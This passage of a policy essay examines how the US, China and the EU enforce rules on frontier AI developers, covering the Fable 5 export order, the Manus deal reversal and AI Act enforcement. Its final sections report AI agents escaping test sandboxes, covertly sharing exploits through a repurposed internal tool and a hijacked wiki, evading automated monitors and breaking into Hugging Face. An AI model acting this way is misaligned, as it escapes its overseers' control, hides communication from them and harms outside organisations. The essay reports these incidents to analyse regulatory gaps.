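Export law applies most clearly to the weights, but controlling them wouldn't stop ordinary customers from using the model. Anthropic's description of the letter suggests that Commerce wanted to control any use of the model, which is the hardest position to defend. The bank sends Heron a question and gets back an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this isn't a release of technology. In 2016, BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" was not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown counts three official opinions saying so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority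 over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

Commerce could reply that access to a model can gradually give away the technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the essay argues, the chance of distillation shouldn't make giving access to a model one either. This is a good argument about foreigners inside the United States, but it helps less with users abroad, because the exclusion applies only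 to deemed exports.

Rozenshtein's alternative theory avoids the problem by focusing on the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to build controlled software for cyberattacks, the answer might count as technology, and the user would certainly have received it. The essay objects that the letter restricted two models, not any class of answers, and didn't identify the controlled items that the answers would help make. Commerce would also be restricting answers that don't exist yet, which looks like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

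Even if the theory applies to some answers, it doesn't easily justify a complete ban, because most of what Fable 5 wrote had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Rozenshtein accepts that a complete ban would make sense only if the company's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on how serious the bypass was, which is disputed.

The government had other statutes, but they were no better suited. It has used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but that act forbids controls on "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers. The Commerce Department could instead have put the models on its public list of controlled technologies. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had listed some model weights, but the Trump administration declined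 to enforce the rule and formally removed that control in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

No court has ruled on any of this. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the models' answers were informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

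Anthropic didn't sue, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also get faster results by negotiating. That is probably good advice for a company losing customers every day, but it may leave the law unsettled. The government can issue an order on doubtful authority, get most of what it wants within weeks and withdraw the order before a judge decides whether it was legal.

### What the order achieved

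The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic worked within hours, whereas Italy's regulator was still trying to serve official notice on Clearview three years after fining it. Commerce didn't have to prove that Anthropic had broken a rule or collect any money, because a US-based company could hardly ignore a direct order from the US government.

The episode is also unusually direct evidence of how much a developer's compliance can depend on state enforcement. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request to withdraw the model and then obeyed an order to restrict it within about a day, so its compliance with this one demand depended almost entirely on the government's power to compel it. But Anthropic thought the demand was mistaken, so we can infer little from its refusal about how it treats safety measures that it considers worthwhile. It had already run extensive tests that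 no federal law required. The company also says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

Washington's legal power was stronger over foreigners' use of the models than over Americans' use. Christakis finds no clear law that would have let the administration switch the models off for everyone. Export controls don't stop an American from using an American product at home. In the 1990s, for example, the government restricted exports of strong encryption but not its use inside the country. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can recall food. As a result, the June letter applied to a French engineer protecting a hospital network but not to an American criminal.

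In practice, Americans lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. That may change, because the company has since updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If Anthropic could sort users by nationality, the government could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. Such an order would cause fewer complaints at home, so Washington would be under less pressure to lift it after 18 days.

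The lack of published criteria is a more serious problem than the speed. The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail, so other developers couldn't tell which weaknesses would lead to the same treatment. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, also objects to how the case began. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took his researchers' findings privately to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but Rasser also describes it as a competitor.

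Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency that would match its remedies to the danger. A narrow bypass might require only a repair and extra monitoring, while a dangerous one could lead to restricted access. In an emergency, the agency would have up to 72 hours to check the claim before issuing a temporary order, and it would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days. Critics worry that the industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the industry already had too much influence in June, when one company's untested claim led to the withdrawal of another's products. He is right that a written finding would be an improvement. But if the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, three days would have been a long time to leave the model online.

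The government also used the export controls to change how Anthropic tests its models. Commerce lifted the licence requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic lists four:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
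- It will quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and tell the government about them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Some of the commitments continued Anthropic's existing work with the government, so it is hard to say how much the order added. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But the order of 2 June had said that developers would not need approval before release.

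Other developers had good reason to cooperate after that. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI in late June to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first. An informal request like this can delay foreign access without creating a letter that a court could review.

The voluntary review framework has done little to make the system more predictable. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The administration has since put more emphasis on its September accord with technology companies. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year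 and to aim for a board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Meeting these targets would not help a foreign customer predict when Washington might cut off its access.

### Chokepoints and the search for alternatives

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whichever hub already has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. The US Treasury searched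 SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

The June order is a clear case of the chokepoint effect. Users around the world depended on a model that one company controlled, and one government could give that company orders. The settlement also slightly resembles the panopticon effect, since Anthropic promised to tell US officials about significant misuse of a product with customers worldwide. Domestic institutions were the weak part, because officials had to rely on a law not designed for remote access to AI models.

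AI models are easier to replace than SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, and can't switch to another service unless they switch too, but it can change its AI model without asking anyone. Cutting off a model therefore gives a government less power than cutting off a payment network, unless the government also controls all the good substitutes.

Critics of chokepoint tactics argue that each use encourages others to build alternatives. Russia began developing its own bank-messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians discussed cutting it off from SWIFT. Rasser thinks something similar is happening with AI. He writes that American allies are already looking for ways around the United States, and that each unpredictable shutdown makes cheaper Chinese models more attractive. The immediate reaction in Europe fits his argument. French politicians from the left to the far right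 treated the order as proof that Europe needed its own technology, and a European Commission spokesperson drew a similar lesson. Christakis doubts that Washington was targeting Europe, because the administration apparently wanted the models offline for Americans too. He agrees that the dependence is real but warns that giving up the best defensive tools would leave European hospitals and banks more exposed to attack.

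Angry statements are weak evidence that anyone will switch, and building a replacement is extremely expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems. The paper recommends that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, and the developer can't later switch off those copies.

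The best open-weight models are now good enough to be useful, though they still trail the leading closed models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent software flaws, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary customers.

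If a hospital in São Paulo downloaded Kimi K3, neither the US nor the Chinese government could withdraw its copy by sending the developer a letter. But the hospital would have to buy or rent a group of advanced chips to run the model, because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary server's graphics processors can hold. US export controls apply to many of those chips.

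## What does China require of its developers at home and abroad?

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, faces detailed rules when it offers a chatbot to people in mainland China and far fewer when it supplies anyone else. The main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, have been in force since 15 August 2023. According to AGORA's translation (2023), they cover any company that offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface. They exempt a company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to that public, however capable the model is.

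### Before a service opens

A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. That phrase is vague enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms and from 2023 on deep synthesis (media that AI generates or alters) already used this test, as 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of Chinese AI law. The assessment's technical criteria cover the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*.

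Many of the duties concern what the model generates. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or spreads false information. They must also use lawful training data and guard against discrimination. If a model produces illegal content, the provider has to stop and remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Providers must also label generated images and video. Separate labelling rules, which China added in September 2025, require a label that people can notice and one in the file's metadata.

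Since 15 July 2026, further rules have applied to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, but not to customer service, work assistants or education. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user appears suicidal, it must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. App stores must check that a provider has completed its assessment before listing its app.

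### What the rules leave out

Neither the 2023 measures nor the companion rules set a training-compute threshold or require a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its operators' control. In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, the legal scholar Zou reads the 2023 measures as aimed particularly at the content and security of public-facing services.

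| | China's 2023 measures | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a company under the rules | Offering generative AI to the mainland public | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Main concern | Banned content, discrimination and personal data | Incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1bn of property |
| Models that only the company's staff use | Exempt | Large developers must assess them for catastrophic risk |
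| Main sanction | Suspension of the service | $1m per violation |

The two concerns overlap a little, since a filter that blocks material promoting terrorism may also block some instructions for making weapons. But a content filter doesn't measure what the underlying model can do, and it may miss other dangers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting cyberattacks.

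The binding rules that come closest to addressing frontier risk are those on ethics review, which ten government departments put into force on 2 April 2026, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee to review it. Certain high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. A committee could use this process to examine whether a model helps users work with pathogens, but the duty to review is much looser than a requirement to test the model and publish the result.

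Chinese guidance goes further. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the CAC's direction, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is advisory, so ignoring it is not illegal.

### How officials find and punish breaches

Users can complain to the authorities, and providers must report illegal content. During an inspection, a provider must explain the sources of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and give inspectors technical help. Provincial offices also review companion services' assessment reports every year and can inspect a provider that skipped its assessment. These powers are wider than those of California's attorney general under SB 53, although a company could still give inspectors incomplete answers.

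Officials can respond to a breach of the 2023 measures with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct it. If the company refuses or the breach is serious, they can suspend the service, and other laws provide for police penalties and prosecution. The fines specific to companion services are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a serious breach, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for one that endangers life or health and causes harm. Fines this small matter little to a large company, which has more to fear from losing access to the Chinese market.

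The CAC also enforces its rules through campaigns. One against AI misuse began in April 2025, and in its first stage the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. Its targets included unregistered services, so some companies had evidently launched without registering. We can't tell from these totals how well the rules work, because we don't know how many breaches the regulator missed. We also can't learn much from them about severe risk, because the campaign wasn't designed to find dangerous capabilities.

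### American models in China and Chinese models abroad

If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service. The companion rules don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably don't apply to them.

Blocking is a weak threat to most American developers because they have no consumer AI service in China to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, partly for security reasons. Google moved its search service out of the mainland in 2010 over censorship, and China has blocked Meta's Facebook since 2009. A new entrant would have to satisfy the content rules and China's restrictions on foreign investment. China can keep a model such as GPT-6 Astra from its public, but it can't use access to Chinese consumers to make OpenAI test the model differently.

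Chinese developers have much more to lose at home, but China's service rules don't cover products they offer only abroad. If a company in Hangzhou offered an AI companion only to teenagers in Brazil, neither the 2023 measures nor the companion rules would apply, because both cover only services for the public in mainland China. The ethics review might still apply to development work in Hangzhou. Chinese officials could also enter the company's offices and question its engineers, but they would need a different law to demand changes to the Brazilian service.

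Published weights are harder to classify, because the 2023 measures regulate services and don't mention downloads. A company that runs a downloaded model for the mainland public is a provider and takes on the duties, even if another company trained the model, but a hospital that runs the same weights in São Paulo has no such duties under Chinese law. China restricts exports of some AI technology, but the relevant entry in its catalogue covers speech recognition and AI interaction interfaces only if they are specially designed for Chinese or minority languages, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer.

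### Manus and the company that moved

China has much greater reach when the issue is who owns a technology. The best example is Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports by itself. Engineers at a Beijing company reportedly built its early version. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore, and on 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, and press reports valued it at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

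Ten days later, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would investigate whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade and foreign investment (Liao, 2026, *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*). The review ended on 27 April 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to undo it (Xinhua, 2026, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*). The NDRC published a single sentence and gave no reasons. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, such a decision is final, and the companies couldn't challenge it in a Chinese court.

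The law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". The Chambers analysis suggests that the NDRC treated Manus as one continuous project that had begun in China, so that buying the Singaporean company was an indirect investment in a Chinese one. The decision fits this reading because it refers to the Manus "project" and doesn't name a company. The law firm O'Melveny similarly concludes that moving abroad doesn't free a company from Chinese scrutiny if its core technology, founders or research facilities come from mainland China or keep ties to it. But nobody outside the government knows how strong those ties must be. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), the case was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under review rules dating from 2021, which would leave no earlier decision to compare it with.

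Meta initially told CNN that its acquisition of Manus "complied fully with applicable law" (Liu 2026, *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*). But by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Manus warned some users that it would delete data they had created since the takeover. It resumed independent operation on 1 September with its founders back in charge (Caixin 2026, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*). Caixin had earlier reported that Tencent, Sequoia China, ZhenFund and other former shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion. Its parent company has since raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent (Reuters 2026, *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*).

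China therefore undid a sale between two foreign companies about four months after ordering the reversal. Important people and businesses on the sellers' side were within Chinese officials' reach, so the officials didn't need to seize anything in Singapore or California. Tencent, for example, does most of its business in China and could hardly defy the NDRC. Meta also had something to lose, since it earns advertising revenue from Chinese companies that sell abroad. Singapore doesn't seem to have resisted. According to Caixin, its government said that the affair hadn't broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

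China may have applied the most pressure through the company's founders. The Financial Times reported in March that China had barred two of them, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as advice, according to the Chambers analysis, and the Ministry of Commerce said it was not aware of the matter. Someone already in China would find even informal advice hard to ignore. A company can move its registration to Singapore in a few weeks, but its founders may still have family in Beijing or need to travel there.

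This power is less useful against a company that Chinese engineers found abroad from the start, with foreign investors and no research in China. Analysts told CNN that blocking the deal could encourage engineers to start companies this way. Chinese agencies have also tried to act earlier, telling Moonshot and another developer, StepFun, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that AI companies may still expand abroad.

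The Manus order shows that China could probably make a relocated company run safety tests or report incidents if the company's founders and investors remained within China's reach. The order itself required neither, so it isn't an example of China enforcing its AI safety rules.

### Tight control or selective control?

On one reading, the Chinese state controls its developers closely. Officials can demand an assessment before launch, inspect training data, suspend a service and reverse the sale of a company that has left the country. A developer has little chance of stopping them in court. On this reading, the lack of a detailed law on frontier risk matters less than it would in the United States, because a company asked informally to delay a dangerous model would almost certainly comply.

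The other reading is that the state controls what it cares about most, such as political content and ownership of technology, and leaves companies to manage severe risks largely on their own. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that China's reliance on administrative discretion increases the risk of selective enforcement. The author is a law student and gives no examples of this, but the test for which services need an assessment is vague and leaves officials a lot of choice.

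The second reading fits the published rules better. China may have given developers private instructions about dangerous capabilities, but foreign governments and customers can't rely on instructions they have never seen. The authorities' power to stop a company is also of limited use if they don't know what its model can do. A developer in Hangzhou could train a model that could help a novice make a pathogen and, as long as it kept the model for internal use, never have to file a security assessment under the 2023 measures. If it later published the weights, Chinese officials could punish the company but couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

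## Can the European Union enforce its rules on developers based elsewhere?

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that oblige a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, yet no frontier developer has its headquarters in the EU. The nearest candidate is the French company Mistral. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites outside estimates that Mistral hasn't trained a model with the 10^26 operations that would bring it under California's SB 53. The EU is therefore a market state for the models that concern it most. Its market of about 450 million people is much larger than Brazil's, so a developer has more to lose by staying out.

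### How the Act reaches a foreign company

Under Article 2, as published by ETO AGORA, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of its business, even for free. If the developer of Heron sold access to a bank in Lisbon, the Act would cover Heron, even though the model was trained in the United States and its servers are in Norway.

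A developer from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years, gives the authorities information and cooperates with them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the agreement and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to appoint a representative unless the models pose systemic risk.

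The AI Office can therefore write to an address in Europe, which Italy's regulator lacked when it tried to serve notice on Clearview. But the representative needn't hold any of the developer's money. It may be a specialist firm such as Prighter, which represents several developers.

Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions such harms as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These providers must evaluate their models, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model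 with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to find its own way to prove that it does. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, according to *How Much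 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

### From a request to a fine

The duties for new models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with a developer how the developer's model meets the rules. If these don't settle the matter, it can use increasingly severe powers.

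Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can begin by asking a developer for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline for replying. The developer or its representative must answer, and the developer remains responsible if its lawyers send something incomplete or misleading.

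If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A tester in Brussels can then test a model on a server in Texas without sending an inspector there, which partly avoids the usual problem with borders. But the developer must still provide the access, and the testers have to trust that they are using the same model as the public.

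According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the developer to take steps to comply with the Act, to act against a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are called requests, but a developer that refuses one faces a fine. If the developer offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

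The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first find that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, ignored an information request or gave a misleading answer, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a requested measure (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but that conflicts with the Act's text.

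The two ceilings meet at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100m | €3m | €15m | 15% |
| €500m | €15m | €15m | 3% |
| €20bn | €600m | €600m | 3% |

The fixed amount keeps the fine from being trivial for a small company, and the percentage does the same for a large one. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. California's SB 53 allows only $1 million per violation. A company with €20 billion in turnover and a 5% chance of paying the maximum EU fine would expect to lose €30 million by evading the rules. That is probably more than the cost of answering a letter, but may be less than the profit from releasing a model several months early.

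### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As the founder of Prighter, Mätzler saw the requests from the developers' side, but his firm also benefits if companies take the new rules seriously. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

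Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests. On 1 September the Commission gave the same number and called the requests a preliminary step before possible formal investigations, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

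The Commission hasn't published the list of developers that received its requests. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, said some received none because the Commission had already held close talks with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those left out. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reports that the Commission confirmed it was in contact with both about cybersecurity but wouldn't say whether either was on the list.

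Both companies received requests in October, after disclosing that their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen, without naming companies, said requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape.

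On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that point, the AI Office had announced no finding of a breach and no fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

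California has moved faster and sued OpenAI over the same affair in November, although its attorney general also had trouble getting evidence. The EU has one advantage, because the Commission can itself fine a company for an incomplete answer without proving that the company broke a safety rule.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important of these incidents happened in July, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. KQED reports that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours.

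The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI later said this second model, which it used only for internal research, was the main cause.

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, two OpenAI employees described how this worked. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by Küsters for the think tank cep, retells their account. Several copies of the models were supposed to be working separately, but they turned an internal tool for distributing software libraries into a message board. One copy would post a working exploit, and others would read and reuse it. OpenAI found the board, wiped it and closed the flaws that had allowed it. Within two days, a model that was still running had rebuilt it. The models then resumed sharing exploits and eventually got into Hugging Face.

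OpenAI's monitoring system didn't catch any of this. The first usable clue came about two months later, when unusually heavy model traffic caused an outage. Some of the models' written reasoning apparently identified their actions as illegitimate, but nobody had a reliable way to find those passages among millions of test runs. OpenAI also missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the AI Act covers the incident, those missed signs could help the Commission show negligence.

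An independent assessment by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the models evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, but it isn't clear that any European official could have ordered a pause.

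### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and let companies experiment. Recital 25, which explains the article, extends the protection to work on commercial products (text as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

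Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Only providers of models already on the market must report serious incidents, and OpenAI hadn't released this model and was evaluating it internally. He considers this a structural gap because developers run their most demanding tests of hacking ability before release, when a model is most dangerous and least understood.

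The Commission could dispute this conclusion in at least three ways. One relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. If OpenAI had put it on the EU market by July, the exclusion for testing before release wouldn't cover that model, and OpenAI's duties to manage its risks and report serious incidents would apply. This seems to be the Commission's best argument, but OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model caused most of the damage.

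Another argument relies on an exception within Article 2(8): the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Once the models were attacking a real company, the test was no longer confined to a laboratory. But a court might not accept this argument, because OpenAI had meant the test to stay in a sandbox. The exception fits a company that chooses to try its product on the public much better than one that loses control of an experiment.

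Bloomberg's sources suggest a third approach: treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act requires companies to evaluate advanced models before placing them on the market, as the European Commission (2026) notes in a plan on AI and cybersecurity. This duty would have little effect if Article 2(8) exempted everything a developer did before release. The argument could work for a model that OpenAI later sells in Europe, but it hardly applies to a research model that never leaves the company, unless the company's own use of the model counts as putting it into service.

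No EU court has decided the question, and Constantin reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. A formal investigation would therefore test the Act's reach as well as the two companies' compliance. If the Commission lost, developers would know they could run their riskiest experiments without reporting them to Brussels. Legislators could still amend the Act, but that would take time.

The question also applies to less destructive incidents. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another and made about 18,000 posts. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A spokesperson confirmed the filing and said such reports were "not just a tick-box", but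 he wouldn't say when the filing had arrived.

The Act requires reports "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report an incident that seriously harmed people's health or rights, the environment or property. An incident that causes no measurable harm, like this one, doesn't clearly fall under either. OpenAI may have filed its report because it thought the law required one, or because it wanted to stay on good terms with the Commission.

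Outside researchers discovered the takeover of the wiki, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had detected. A fine for late reporting can pressure a company to report an incident only if the company knows about it. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, which should help if employees know about an incident the company has failed to report.

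Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or in guidance, how developers should report incidents that occur during tests. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Similar investigations would suit frontier models, but the investigators would need access to a developer's machines, most of which are outside the EU.

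Countries outside the EU might benefit from what such investigators learned. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. Brazil could in principle receive through Brussels an incident report that California's officials have no power to send it under SB 53.

### Staff, speed and Washington

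In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety. In July, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 employees in six teams. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. Together, these two teams had little more than two people for each of the about 30 companies that received requests, and they also had other work to do.

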